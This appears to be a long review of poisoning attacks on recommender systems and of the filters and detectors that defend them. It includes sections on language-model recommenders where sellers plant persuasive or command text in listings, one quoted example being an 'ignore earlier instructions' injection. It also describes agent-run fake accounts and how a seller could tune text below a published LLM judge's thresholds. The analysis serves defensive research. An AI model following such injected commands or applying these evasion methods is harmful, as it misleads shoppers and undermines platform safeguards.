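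Losing a link may especially harm LightGCN. Li and Yang (2025), in *Denoised Recommendation Model with Collaborative Signal Decoupling*, point out that removing one link can interrupt paths between other users and items. If Ben's purchase of a strap is the only link between Ana and the tuner, deleting it weakens a recommendation to Ana even though her own record is unchanged. This would fit the results for DP and Rev on Gowalla and Yelp, where the relative increase was larger with LightGCN than with matrix factorisation in all four comparisons.

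A filter that works with vectors learned from poisoned data may also misidentify which users are normal. Suppose eight genuine customers and 317 fake accounts have interacted with an obscure item. Each genuine customer has the vector (0, 1), each fake account has (1, 0), and training sets the item's vector to the average over all 325 accounts, (0.975, 0.025). A fake interaction then scores 0.975 and a genuine one 0.025, so the filter deletes the genuine interactions first, which would be induced false positives. This example explains how the fakes survive better than it explains why they do more damage than they would without a filter, since eight customers have little effect among 317 fakes.

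Zhang and colleagues' own research on vulnerable users suggests another mechanism. They found that attacks are more likely to reach users whose data the recommender fits closely, because it learns false patterns along with true ones. If StDenoise deletes the interactions that fit worst, the remaining data should be easier to fit, and more users might become vulnerable.

Two other explanations would be less worrying. StDenoise deletes interactions, not whole accounts, so it may have removed the fake users' least convincing interactions and kept those that promote the target. That would have improved an imperfect attack, as happened when a filter deleted the careless vendor's 1-star ratings, without necessarily changing the worst case. Alternatively, the systems with and without the filter may have been trained with different settings, since Zhang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and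 a regularisation setting for the recommenders and the defences.

A simple experiment could narrow down the cause by training the recommender, without a filter but with the same settings, on the complete genuine data plus the fake interactions that survived StDenoise. If the hit ratio stayed near 5.965%, the removal of the other fake interactions would explain the increase. If it fell back to around 1.8%, the loss of genuine data would probably be the cause. Nobody seems to have published this test.

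### How much the increases matter

On Yelp, a hit ratio of 5.965% means that each target appeared in about 1,890 users' lists, compared with about 560 without the filter. For the DP attack, the number rose from about 140 without the filter to about 1,250 with it. An obscure business might pay well for that much exposure, even though the hit ratio is small.

However, the lists had 50 places, and few people scroll that far. The reported nDCG for the targets was 1.472% for the Rev attack with StDenoise. If nDCG was calculated separately for each target, the average score per appearance was about 0.25, the score for an item in 15th place. An attack that gets items into the top 50 may therefore matter much less on a page that shows ten.

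Many of the smaller increases could be due to chance. The two large increases on Yelp are clear, with Rev rising from 1.761 ± 0.368% to 5.965 ± 0.375% and DP from 0.451 ± 0.040% to 3.939 ± 0.417%. The bandwagon attack's increase on Yelp, from 1.286 ± 0.351% to 1.609 ± 0.381%, could easily have been a decrease. The error ranges with and without the filter are separate in only seven of StDenoise's 15 increases and only one of GraphRfi's seven (the DP attack on Yelp with LightGCN).

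The point at which training stops is another source of uncertainty. Every 30 rounds of training on Gowalla, Zhang and colleagues checked which users had a target in their top 50. Most users who were in this group at some point entered or left it more than once. A filter that made training stop earlier or later could therefore change the measured hit ratio even if it had no other effect.

### RecAD's counterintuitive result

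A year before the Yelp results, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) reported a filter that seemed to help attackers. Their *RecAD* is a software library for testing attacks and defences on the same data. On MovieLens film ratings, they tested a detector called PCASelectUser, which deletes the accounts that contribute least to the main patterns of variation among users. It markedly weakened the bandwagon attack and Legup, but the targets of two other attacks, AverageAttack and WGAN, ranked higher after filtering.

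Wang and colleagues suggest that the fake users looked too much like real ones, or that the detector wasn't built to recognise them. Either would explain why the detector missed fake users, but not why the attack did better with the filter, because a filter that only misses fakes leaves the attack unchanged. Without a filter, AverageAttack lowered the targets' hit ratio for top-10 lists from 0.50% to 0.16%, and WGAN lowered it to 0.23%, so both attacks had backfired. A simpler explanation is that the filter removed some of the fake users, which could have raised the hit ratio by undoing part of a failed attack. These two results are therefore weak evidence that a filter can help a competent attacker.

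The detector caught 5.7% of WGAN's fake users and wrongly deleted 1.4% of the genuine ones. Because genuine users far outnumbered fake ones, only 17 of every 100 accounts it deleted were fake. Against a random attack and another simple attack, it caught no fake users and still deleted 1.7% of genuine ones. Yet its precision and recall on genuine users were above 95% throughout, so reporting only those figures would make the detector look excellent. Wang and colleagues recommend evaluating both the detector's labels and the resulting recommendations.

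### What later work has found

In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, the most direct counterexample, every defence weakened every attack. Its filter for fake users was of the same PCA type and was also tested on MovieLens, and the attacks did raise the targets' hit ratio. Across two recommenders, the filter reduced the success of the six attacks aimed at the whole user base by only 1% to 13%. The highest hit ratio fell from 1.94% to 1.87% on one recommender and from 2.61% to 2.55% on the other.

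Zeng, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *Are We Really Making Recommendations Robust?*, retested six denoising methods with four recommenders and three datasets. They studied ordinary noise such as accidental clicks, not attacks, and did not test StDenoise. No method was consistently best. For example, T-CE, which drops the interactions that the recommender fits worst, raised LightGCN's recall on MovieLens from 12.8% to 13.8% but lowered it on Yelp from 5.3% to 4.2%. On a news dataset in which 61% of the clicks were noise, the denoised recommenders got worse as training went on.

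Zeng and colleagues attribute part of the inconsistency to when training stops. Researchers usually stop when the error on a held-out sample is lowest, but that sample also contains noise. When they discarded the worst-fitting fifth of the held-out sample and trained on all the training data without denoising, the result on MovieLens sometimes matched or beat the denoising methods. If a denoiser can't be relied on to improve recommendations when nobody is attacking, a platform has little reason to expect one to stop an attacker. No independent test of StDenoise against attacks seems to have appeared since 2024.

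## Fake profiles made to look genuine: what adaptive attackers leave of a detector's protection

Worst-case bounds also cover adaptive attackers. Examples are PORE's certificate and the proof that a filter can't make things worse if it deletes only fake profiles. A detection rate measured on known attacks may not hold against an adaptive attacker, who can use knowledge of the detector to submit different profiles.

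A detector can still be useful when its detection rate falls to zero. Suppose the guitar shop deletes any account with a rating more than 2.5 stars from the product's average before the attack. No genuine account breaks this rule, but the capo seller's original profile does, because it gives the capo five stars (average 1.5) and the tuner one (average 4.5). The detection rate is therefore 100%. The seller then learns the rule and gives the capo four stars and the tuner two, so the rule catches none of his profiles. But each profile now reduces the tuner's six-point lead by two points instead of four, so he needs four profiles to win Ana's list, compared with two without the filter.

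What matters for vulnerability is therefore how much harm the best surviving attack can do. Most experiments on detectors don't measure this.

### Data-cleaning filters and their certificates

Filters that stop known attacks can still fail against attacks designed to evade them. In 2018 Koh and colleagues tested five common filters for classifiers, and none of the existing attacks they tried got past them. They then designed three new attacks to evade the filters. With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%, despite the filters. The lower figures are for clean data, so the experiment shows that the filters gave poor protection, but not that using them was worse than having no filter.

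A year earlier, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had published a certificate for filtered classifiers that covers adaptive attackers. Let $D_c$ be the $n$ clean training points, $F$ the set of points the filter accepts, and $D_p$ the poisoned points, at most $\varepsilon n$ of them. Training picks the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest total loss $L$, a measure of error that is never negative. The loss on the clean points alone can't exceed the loss on all points, so

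$$\frac{1}{n} L(\hat\theta; D_c) \;\le\; \max_{D_p \subseteq F,\; |D_p| \le \varepsilon n} \;\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p).$$

For many simple classifiers, a computer can calculate or tightly bound the right-hand side. If it is small, no attack that gets past the filter can raise the average loss much.

The certificate requires that the filter keep the clean points that matter and that there be enough data for the training loss to be close to the loss on new points. The simple form above also requires $F$ to be fixed before the attack, but all five filters in the 2018 experiments learned their rules from poisoned data.

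One of those filters removed points that were far from their nearest neighbours, so a few poisoned points placed close together could evade it by serving as one another's neighbours. Fixing the rule in advance would have prevented this. An attacker could still have chosen harmful points that the fixed rule accepted, but the certificate would at least have quantified the damage.

The certificate bounds a classifier's average loss. Even if someone extended it to recommenders, a low bound wouldn't rule out an attack that promotes a single item.

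### When a detector can't beat chance

Some attacks defeat every detector that relies on a given set of features. Researchers often measure detectors by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake account gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5.

Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, prove a simple limit. Let $\pi(x)$ be the features of account $x$ that the detector can use. If these features have the same distribution among fake and genuine accounts, then

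$$\text{AUC}\big(f(\pi(x))\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every scoring rule $f$, however complicated. The proof takes one step, because applying the same rule to two identical distributions gives two identical distributions of scores. At every threshold, the detector then flags the same share of genuine accounts as of fakes. Setting it to catch 30% of the fakes would mean deleting 30% of the genuine users.

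The proposition doesn't show that a harmful attack can meet its condition. If fake profiles were drawn independently from the same distribution as genuine ones in every respect, they would rate the capo no more often and no higher than honest customers do. To promote the capo, fake profiles must differ from genuine ones in something the recommender learns from, and a detector fails if its features don't capture that difference.

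Swarup and colleagues tested an attack that nearly meets the condition. Each fake profile copies a genuine user's items and adds one to three target items. Their detectors used the vectors that LightGCN learns for each user. LightGCN uses which items a user rated but ignores the number of stars, so changing the stars doesn't affect these vectors.

| Dataset | AUC, standard attacks | AUC, copied profiles |
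|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Amazon musical instruments | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| CiaoDVD | 0.88 | 0.85 |

In a harder version of the MovieLens test, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.51. It is unclear why the results differ between datasets, as neither the number of items nor the number of ratings per user explains the differences. Changing the recommender doesn't reliably help. Against copied profiles, vectors from matrix factorisation gave a higher AUC than LightGCN's on MovieLens and musical instruments, but a lower one on CiaoDVD.

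The detectors also became overconfident. The gap between the probabilities they assigned and the true frequencies averaged 0.6 percentage points against the easiest attack on MovieLens and 37 points against the copied profiles. This matters for filters that use such probabilities as weights, as GraphRfi does.

### Finding the copy also finds the original

A much simpler check works well against copied profiles. For each account, Swarup and colleagues found the other account with the most similar set of items and used that similarity as the suspicion score. The AUC was between 0.92 and 0.97 in all four tests with copied profiles, including those where the learned vectors did no better than chance.

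The check works because it compares accounts with each other. A copy of Ben's profile looks normal on its own, since Ben is a normal customer, but two almost identical profiles are unusual.

However, Ben's profile is as similar to the copy as the copy is to his, so the check gives both accounts a high score, and a filter that deletes high scorers would delete Ben too. The published figures fit this explanation. On MovieLens, about 5% of the accounts were fake. If every fake tied with the user it copied, and these pairs ranked above everyone else, the AUC would be about 0.975 and half of the flagged accounts would be genuine, a precision of 0.5. The measured average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was between 0.50 and 0.57 across the four tests.

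These would be induced false positives, because Ben's account looks suspicious only after someone copies it. By copying accounts, an attacker could remove genuine users of his choice, losing roughly one fake account for each. The detector in front of PORE failed in the same way when it deleted the seven customers with Ben's ratings. Keeping the older account of each pair would protect Ben, provided the attacker can't fake the dates.

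Swarup and colleagues measured only detection, so their results don't show how much the copied profiles promoted their targets.

### A detector that catches 1.2% of fakes

*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured both the effect of an attack and how well a detector catches it. The attack was aimed at generative recommenders, which produce a code for the next item piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces a sentence. It promotes a target item to users who have just interacted with a particular popular item. With fakes making up 0.5% of the training histories, the attack added 22 to 37 percentage points, depending on the dataset, to the share of such cases in which the target reached the top ten. The effect on all users would be smaller, since most haven't just interacted with the popular item.

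The detector was Fraudulent Action Propagation, a 2015 method that starts from a few suspicious users and spreads suspicion to others through the items they have in common. Zhang and colleagues set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of genuine users. It caught between 0.0% and 1.2% of the fakes, and less than 1% in ten of the twelve tests. Flagging accounts at random would have caught about 1%. The attack was not designed around this detector, so an attacker may not need to adapt to it.

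Suppose a platform with 100,000 genuine users and 500 fakes deletes every account this detector flags.

| | Genuine users left | Fakes left | Fakes per 1,000 genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100,000 | 500 | 5.00 |
| Detector, best result (1.2%) | 99,000 | 494 | 4.99 |
| Random deletion of 1% | 99,000 | 495 | 5.00 |
| Detector, worst result (0.0%) | 99,000 | 500 | 5.05 |

Even at its best, the detector deletes 1,000 genuine users to remove six fakes. If the deletions are spread evenly, recommendations hardly change, and the main harm is to the people who lose their influence or their accounts.

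The result is different if the deletions are concentrated in one group. Suppose 2,000 of the genuine users buy guitar accessories, all 500 fakes pose as such customers, and all 1,000 wrongly deleted users belong to this group. The number of fakes per 1,000 genuine accessory buyers would then rise from 250 to 494. Nobody has measured how the false positives were distributed in these tests.

A different detector did better, with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.71. It measures how far an account's history lies from typical histories in the recommender's internal representation. Against the older bandwagon attack, its AUC was between 0.88 and 0.94. An AUC of 0.7 is better than chance, but a filter that relied on it would have to let most fakes through or delete many genuine users. Zhang and colleagues left a systematic study of defences to others.

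### An attack that changes course when it meets resistance

In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested AGAS, an attack in which language-model agents control a group of fake accounts. The agents slow down or change tactics when the recommendations shown to their own accounts suggest that the platform is discounting their activity. AGAS is therefore adaptive in that it probes a defence, even if the attacker has never seen the defence's code.

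Five detectors caught 26% to 35% of AGAS's fake users, compared with 57% to 92% for three earlier attacks. On the smallest MovieLens dataset with matrix factorisation, AGAS put an unpopular target in the top ten for 4.0% of test users. The figure was 1.4% for the best earlier attack and 0.2% without an attack.

Without false positive rates, which Nguyen and colleagues don't report, we can't tell whether a detection rate of 30% is more useful than one of 1.2%. Their other figures allow an estimate. For one detector on the same MovieLens dataset, accuracy was 38.5%, precision 36.0% and recall 34.5%. If all three come from the same counts, about 48% of the test accounts were fake, and the detector flagged about 58% of the genuine accounts but only 34.5% of the fake ones.

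The same calculation for PoisonRec, an earlier attack, gives a false positive rate of about 5%. A rise from 5% to 58% would mean that AGAS made many more genuine users look suspicious. But the calculation also gives a different share of fakes for PoisonRec, 35%, so the test sets may have differed, or the published figures may be averages that can't be combined this way. Until someone publishes the raw counts, which would settle the question, the result is good evidence that detectors struggle with AGAS but weak evidence that AGAS induces false positives.

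### Does stealth make an attack weaker?

A detector protects the platform even when it catches no attackers, if they have to weaken their attack to avoid detection. *IndirectAD* is one of the few papers to measure this trade-off directly. Its attack links the target item to a second item that is easier to promote. A detector can look for profiles with telltale combinations of items, so including both items in fewer of the fake profiles should make those profiles harder to spot.

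The table gives results on Amazon book data with ten fake users, or 0.1% of the users in the data the attacker worked from. An AUC closer to 0.5 means the attack is harder to detect.

| Attack | Fakes containing both items | Target hit ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier injection attack | – | 0.31% | 0.60 |
| *IndirectAD* | 100% | 0.74% | 0.72 |
| | 70% | 0.55% | 0.67 |
| | 50% | 0.61% | 0.72 |
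| | 30% | 0.40% | 0.61 |

The stealthiest version was about as hard to detect as the earlier attack, but it lost nearly half of *IndirectAD*'s effect. A platform would benefit somewhat from that reduction even if the detector caught few of the fakes.

The trade-off between evasion and effectiveness is not dependable, though, so an operator can't assume that an attack that evades a detector is weaker. The 50% version was less effective and slightly easier to detect than the original. With only five fake users, the 70% version was harder to detect than the original and apparently more effective, with a hit ratio of 0.27% compared with 0.19%, though the error ranges overlap. AGAS was also harder to detect and more effective than earlier attacks.

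The paper also tested Fraudulent Action Propagation, whose AUC was at most 0.22. That is far worse than guessing, because the detector consistently rated the fakes as less suspicious than genuine users. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of at least 0.78 on this attack, but an operator wouldn't know to do that beforehand, and the reversal would ruin the detector against the attacks it does recognise. Used as intended, the detector would tend to delete genuine users first, increasing the fakes' share of the data.

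### GraphRfi and the fakes labelled as genuine

GraphRfi reduces the weight of suspicious users instead of deleting them, so its mistakes should do less damage. But Lai and colleagues found in 2022 that it is vulnerable to errors in its training labels. It learns to recognise fraud from accounts already labelled as fake or genuine, and some of the labels will be wrong. They assumed that the operator had correctly labelled 30% of the injected fakes and marked the rest as genuine. As training went on, the fraud scores GraphRfi gave the mislabelled fakes kept falling until they were close to those of real users, so those fakes ended up with almost full weight.

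In some tests, deleting the 30% of injected fakes that the operator had recognised was no better than leaving them in, probably because GraphRfi then had fewer examples of fraud to learn from. The proof about filters that delete only fakes does not apply here, because it assumes that harm depends only on the data that reach the recommender, and GraphRfi also uses the labels. After the deletion, every remaining injected fake is labelled "genuine". If the attacker had submitted only those fakes to begin with, the operator would have labelled about 30% of them as fake.

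Lai and colleagues' repair treats the labels as uncertain. It starts from a 20% chance that an account labelled genuine is fake, and revises the estimate during training. The next table gives target hit ratios in top-10 lists for a matrix-factorisation recommender under their MetaC attack, with fakes equal to 1% of users. The ordinary detector trusts the labels.

| Dataset | No attack | Undefended | Ordinary detector | Repaired detector |
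|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.214 | 0.701 | 0.339 | 0.309 |
| Amazon films | 0.183 | 0.606 | 0.563 | 0.539 |

On Yelp, even the ordinary detector removed most of the attack's effect, although the operator had recognised fewer than a third of the fakes. On the Amazon data, both detectors helped only a little. The repaired detector lowered the hit ratio in all 20 tests, which covered the two datasets, two attacks and five attack sizes. The ordinary detector raised it in two of those tests, both on the Amazon data.

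These results are encouraging, but MetaC optimises its profiles against the recommender without the repaired detector. An attacker who included the detector in the optimisation might do better. The 30% is also an assumption, and the 2026 measurements suggest a real operator might recognise far fewer.

### What evasion costs

A filter that stops attacks made without it in mind still has some value, because many attackers won't bother to design an attack that evades it. Koh and colleagues' attackers had to know the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The researchers deliberately gave them this knowledge, since a defence should hold up even if the details leak, but few real sellers would have all three.

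More recent attacks need fewer resources. AGAS has no access to the recommender's internals, and it got a target into the top ten in about 24 minutes using tens of thousands of tokens (the units of text that language models process), while an earlier attack by language-model agents needed millions. AlignPoison gathers information about the recommender by requesting recommendations. On the short-video data, 100 requests gave it a gain of 22.5 percentage points, close to the 23.2 from an unrestricted search. Even 20 requests gave 18.4, so a limit on requests would have to be very strict to make much difference.

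Accounts may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. *IndirectAD* needed only a handful of fake users on its test data, but 0.05% of a platform with a million users is 500 accounts. The attacker has to get each one through registration and bot checks and build up a plausible history for it, and the experiments didn't include this. In the guitar shop, the fixed rule doubled the number of accounts the seller needed without catching any of his adapted profiles. To find out whether a real detector does the same, researchers would have to optimise the attack separately with and without the detector, and compare how many accounts each version needs for the same hit ratio.

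## Filters that screen product text for recommenders built on language models

In older recommenders, titles and descriptions mostly supplemented ratings and clicks. When a language model makes the recommendation, the wording of titles and descriptions can decide the ranking. Sellers write this text and can usually edit it when they like. They can then check the recommendations and try again without waiting for the platform to retrain the model. The attack budget is therefore a limit on how a seller may edit one listing, and a detector that looks for suspicious accounts has nothing to examine.

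In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rank about ten products or web pages for each of 576 searches. The item they chose to promote ranked in the top three in 16.5% of searches before they added text written like a customer review, and in 66.7% after. One such text, in which a supposed customer described trying the rival hoses and finding them worse, moved an engine hose from tenth place to first.

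### How GuardAgent learns its rules

GuardAgent, the detector that Yang and colleagues built, uses language models and a written list of rules for recognising manipulation. It starts with a few general rules and improves them in a loop:

1. A language model receives an honest listing and a manipulated version of it, and uses the current rules to pick the manipulated one.
2. GuardAgent compares the answer with the correct label and stores the pair if the answer was wrong.
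3. After three mistakes, a stronger model reviews them together. It looks for features of the honest texts that caused false alarms and signs of manipulation that the first model overlooked, then revises the rules.
4. GuardAgent saves the new rules in a short-term memory and the labelled examples in a long-term one.

After learning, GuardAgent classifies listings one at a time, using the final rules and the three most similar examples from its memory.

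With the starting rules unchanged, a language model caught 75% of the manipulated Amazon titles and flagged 8% of the honest ones. GuardAgent improved these figures to the 88% and 3% mentioned earlier. On Yelp business names, it caught 68% of the manipulated names and flagged 1% of the honest ones. Manipulations that replaced words with similar ones were the hardest to catch, probably because honest names vary so much.

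Yang and colleagues trained GuardAgent on six types of attack and tested it on a seventh, DrunkAgent. GuardAgent caught every case, with almost no false positives. But the published example of DrunkAgent's text is far from subtle. It combines a command to ignore earlier instructions with a claim, surrounded by rows of exclamation marks, that a guitar tuner deserves the top ranking. GuardAgent's rules already covered odd punctuation and superlatives, so the result shows that they work on a new attack with familiar signs.

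Yang and colleagues tested GuardAgent on unseen attacks, but none was designed to evade it. An adaptive seller could stick to replacing words, or keep trying. If every manipulated Amazon title had an independent 12% chance of getting past the filter, a seller who tried five would have a 47% chance that at least one got through. At the Yelp rate, the chance would be 85%. Real attempts aren't independent, and the platform could suspend the seller after the first flag. But the test included only manipulations that had succeeded in promoting their product, so the ones GuardAgent missed were effective attacks. Yang and colleagues didn't measure the target hit ratio after filtering, so the remaining harm is unknown.

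GuardAgent also needs correct labels while it learns. The researchers had them because they knew which texts the attacks had produced. A platform that keeps old versions of its listings could build similar pairs, but someone would have to decide which edits were manipulation and which ordinary marketing. Wrong labels could lead to wrong rules, much as GraphRfi made errors after training on fakes labelled as genuine. Yang and colleagues leave learning from weaker labels to future work.

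### Most of the flagged listings may be honest

GuardAgent's precision depends heavily on how common manipulation is, as the earlier example with 10,000 listings showed. The table extends that calculation to other shares of manipulated items, using the Amazon rates and a shop with 100,000 items.

| Share manipulated | Manipulated items flagged | Honest items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
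| 50% | 44,000 | 1,500 | 97% |
| 10% | 8,800 | 2,700 | 77% |
| 1% | 880 | 2,970 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 88 | 2,997 | 3% |

If 1% of items were manipulated, a filter with the Yelp rates would raise 680 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, a precision of 41%, but it would miss nearly a third of the manipulated items. At the Amazon detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.9% for half the flags to be correct.

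Yang and colleagues recommend that people review high-impact decisions. For the shop with 1% manipulation, this means checking 3,850 flagged listings, which would take about 64 hours at one minute each. That is manageable for a first pass, since the shop would later need to check only new and edited listings. Automatically deleting every flagged listing would be much harder to justify.

Wrongly deleting honest products also helps any manipulated listing that gets past the filter. Suppose the capo's seller finds wording that GuardAgent misses but that lifts the capo only to 11th place. If the filter removes 3% of honest products at random, it has a 26% chance of removing at least one of the ten products above the capo, which would move the capo into the top ten.

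This doesn't necessarily make the shop more vulnerable. Without the filter, the seller could have used stronger wording that GuardAgent would have caught, and that wording might have put the capo in first place. Only an experiment with separately optimised attacks, as described earlier, could show whether the benefit of blocking that wording outweighs the harm from the wrong deletions.

### Judging listings by how they persuade

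SCI-Defense comes closer to such an experiment. Its main component is a language model that scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims that everyone buys the product, urgency, attacks on competitors, and step-by-step reasoning that ends in a recommendation. With $s_j$ for the five scores, $w_j$ for fixed weights that add up to 1, and $m$ for the highest score, the overall score is

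$$S = \max\Big(\sum_j w_j s_j,\; b(m)\Big), \qquad b(m) = 0.5 + 0.6\,(m - 0.65) \text{ if } m \ge 0.65, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

SCI-Defense flags a listing if $S$ is at least 0.55. The engine hose scored 0.9 for guided reasoning, 0.8 for attacks on competitors and zero for the rest. The weighted average is 0.34, but $b(0.9)$ is 0.65, so the filter flagged the listing. Scores come in steps of 0.1, so in practice one device at 0.8 is enough to flag a listing. Two smaller checks detect garbled text and listings stuffed with search terms. The recommender ranks everything as usual, and SCI-Defense then moves the flagged listings to the bottom.

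Yu and colleagues chose the thresholds on separate data, aiming to catch as many attacks as possible while flagging at most 1% of honest texts. On the test data, the false positive rate was 1.2%, slightly above the target. They disclose that they dropped one component after seeing test results, which slightly weakens the test, although results on the separate data also supported dropping it.

SCI-Defense caught 90% of the attacks that appended step-by-step reasoning and 96% of those that appended reviews. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had moved their target into the top three. At these rates, in the shop with 1,000 manipulated items out of 100,000, it would correctly flag about 930 items and wrongly flag about 1,190.

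Yu and colleagues also counted the honest listings that lost their place, which few studies of filters do. They compared SCI-Defense with two simpler defences, one that paraphrases every listing and one that cuts every description to 500 characters.

| | Paraphrasing | Cutting | SCI-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks blocked, out of 105 | 98 | 104 | 104 |
| Honest listings altered or demoted | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
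| Honest listings pushed out of the top three, out of 1,078 | 43 | 48 | 6 |

Paraphrasing pushed at least 12% of the honest listings in the top three out of their places, compared with about 2% for SCI-Defense. The 43 listings in the last row are only 4% of the 1,078, but most of the 1,078 weren't in the top three to begin with. The 12% is 43 out of the 360 top-three places across the 120 searches.

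Demoting listings after the ranking also limits how much a wrong flag can help an attacker. An unflagged listing in fourth place reaches the top three only if the filter flags one of the three above it. If false positives are spread evenly at a rate of 1.2%, this happens about 3.6% of the time.

### What gets past the persuasion filter

Attacked listings had a median length of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest ones. A filter that checked only length caught 87% of the reasoning attacks and 80% of the review attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. Yu and colleagues therefore shortened the attacks until the attacked listings were no longer than honest ones, after which the length check did no better than chance.

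SCI-Defense could still partly distinguish the shortened attacks from honest text, but at its chosen threshold it stopped few of them. In one version, the target reached the top three in 19.0% of cases without the filter and 18.5% with it. But the shortened attacks were also much weaker than the full-length ones, which put the target in the top three in 51% of cases without a filter. If a seller could choose only between these attacks, SCI-Defense would reduce the seller's best result from 51% to 18.5%, even though it hardly affects the shortened attack.

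A seller who knows the scoring rule could probably do better. Yu and colleagues published the judge's full prompt, so he could run a similar judge and tone down his text until no device scored above 0.7. A listing with 0.7 for guided reasoning, 0.7 for attacks on competitors and zero for the rest would score 0.53 overall, just below the threshold. Nobody has measured how persuasive such a text would be. Yu and colleagues leave to future work a full test against an attacker who knows the filter. They also assume that the attacker edits only his own listing, so they don't cover an attacker who plants a command in a competitor's text to make the platform suppress that brand.

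Some texts get through because they aren't written to persuade. One attack listed every conceivable use for a product, such as "from cars and trucks to motorcycles and RVs". SCI-Defense caught 0.8% of these texts, and they improved the product's rank in 17.5% of searches. The filter was also weaker on web pages, where it caught 50% of the reasoning attacks and 77% of the review attacks.

### When a manipulated listing looks ordinary

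The attack in *C3H* leaves even less for a filter to find. The seller deletes some words from the title, moves the most useful ones to the front, and crops or brightens the photo, but adds no words. A program picks the words by using public models to estimate which features will stand out in both the text and the picture. The seller doesn't need to query the recommender while preparing the edit.

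On data from a short-video platform, these edits raised the average share of users with the target items in their top 20 from zero to 27.3%. With each of the three filters mentioned earlier, which reject 5% to 10% of clean items, the share was between 27.1% and 27.4%. Across two kinds of prompt and two list lengths, the filters raised the share in six of twelve comparisons and lowered it in the other six, but the differences are too small to show that the filters helped the attack.

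The averages cover only nine target items. If a filter had removed one with typical exposure, the average would have dropped by about three points, so the filters apparently let all nine through. A filter that rejected manipulated items as often as clean ones would let all nine through between 39% and 63% of the time. The experiment therefore shows no sign that the filters could recognise the edits, but a larger test might have found a weak ability to do so.

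The seller makes only the kinds of edits that honest sellers make all the time, so a stricter outlier filter would mainly increase the number of honest listings rejected. *C3H* suggests monitoring edits or converting all listings to a standard form, but tests neither and warns that both may reject legitimate edits or make recommendations worse.

### Filters that rewrite the text

A filter that rewrites listings can weaken an attack without recognising it. The proof for filters that only delete text doesn't cover this kind of filter, because the attacker may be unable to submit the rewritten text himself.

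*VENOMREC* reports a case where rewriting strengthened an attack. The attack uses compromised accounts, equal to 0.1% of users, to post altered text and images that the recommender learns from. One filter standardised the poisoned text by converting it to lower case, removing punctuation and repeated words, and limiting its length. Another removed rare words. The table shows the share of users who saw the target on Amazon clothing data, with prompts that included examples.

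| List length | No filter | Standardised text | Rare words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 11.6% | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Top 10 | 26.0% | 30.0% | 24.3% |
| Top 20 | 71.7% | 71.0% | 68.2% |

Standardising the text raised the target's exposure in the short lists, where exposure matters most. The increase largely disappeared with prompts that had no examples. Without error ranges, we can't tell how much of the increase is due to chance.

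Even if the increase is real, the filter may not have made the system more vulnerable. The attacker could have written the text in lower case without repeated words himself, as long as this didn't make it too conspicuous. The filter may just have improved an imperfect attack, as did the filter that deleted the careless vendor's 1-star ratings. The experiment also applied this filter only to the poisoned text. A real platform doesn't know which text is poisoned, so it would have to standardise honest listings too, and *VENOMREC* didn't measure the effects of that.

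Paraphrasing catches some manipulation that detection misses. Yu and colleagues tested 51 rewritten listings that had reached the top three with invented quotations, made-up statistics and similar tricks. Paraphrasing blocked 35 of them, while SCI-Defense blocked 10. But paraphrasing also pushed out 30 of 44 listings that had reached the top three through legitimate improvements, such as clearer wording, whereas SCI-Defense pushed out none. A platform that paraphrases everything therefore removes much of the benefit of writing a good description.

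### A purifier that edits users' histories

Filters can also rewrite the other part of the prompt, the user's history. In *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation*, Ning, Fan and Li (2025) consider sellers who use enticing pictures and titles to get clicks from people who don't really want the product. Those clicks enter the users' histories and mislead the recommender.

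The purifier RETURN records how often other customers chose each pair of items and how far apart the two items were in their histories. It then looks for items in a customer's history that rarely occur with the rest. It deletes items that never do and replaces those that seldom do with items that fit better. The number of items it treats as suspicious varies at random, so it produces ten cleaned versions of the history and combines the recommendations from each version by vote.

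Ning and colleagues tested it against an attack that inserts three harmful items into each history, which lowers the general quality of recommendations rather than promoting a target item. The table shows how often the item a user chose next was among the top five recommendations.

| | MovieLens | LastFM music data |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 21.2% | 4.0% |
| Attack, no filter | 6.5% | 1.4% |
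| Attack, paraphrased prompt | 6.3% | 1.8% |
| Attack, prompt split into different word pieces | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Attack, RETURN | 13.8% | 2.7% |
| No attack, RETURN | 16.8% | 3.8% |

RETURN recovered about half of the lost quality. Splitting the prompt differently was far worse than doing nothing, because this recommender identifies items by numbers and the filter broke the numbers apart. Paraphrasing has a similar weakness, since a language model can't sensibly rephrase an item number. Both of these filters did damage even though no attacker had adapted to them.

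On MovieLens, users with clean histories lost about a fifth of their successful recommendations under RETURN, although Ning and colleagues conclude that it has little effect on such users. Averaged over all users, RETURN improves recommendations only when the attacker has altered more than 37% of histories on MovieLens, or more than 18% on LastFM. The published loss for clean histories is larger on data from the shopping site Taobao, from 14.2% to 10.1%. However, all four results for clean Taobao histories are identical to those for a simplified version of RETURN under attack, so they may be a copying error.

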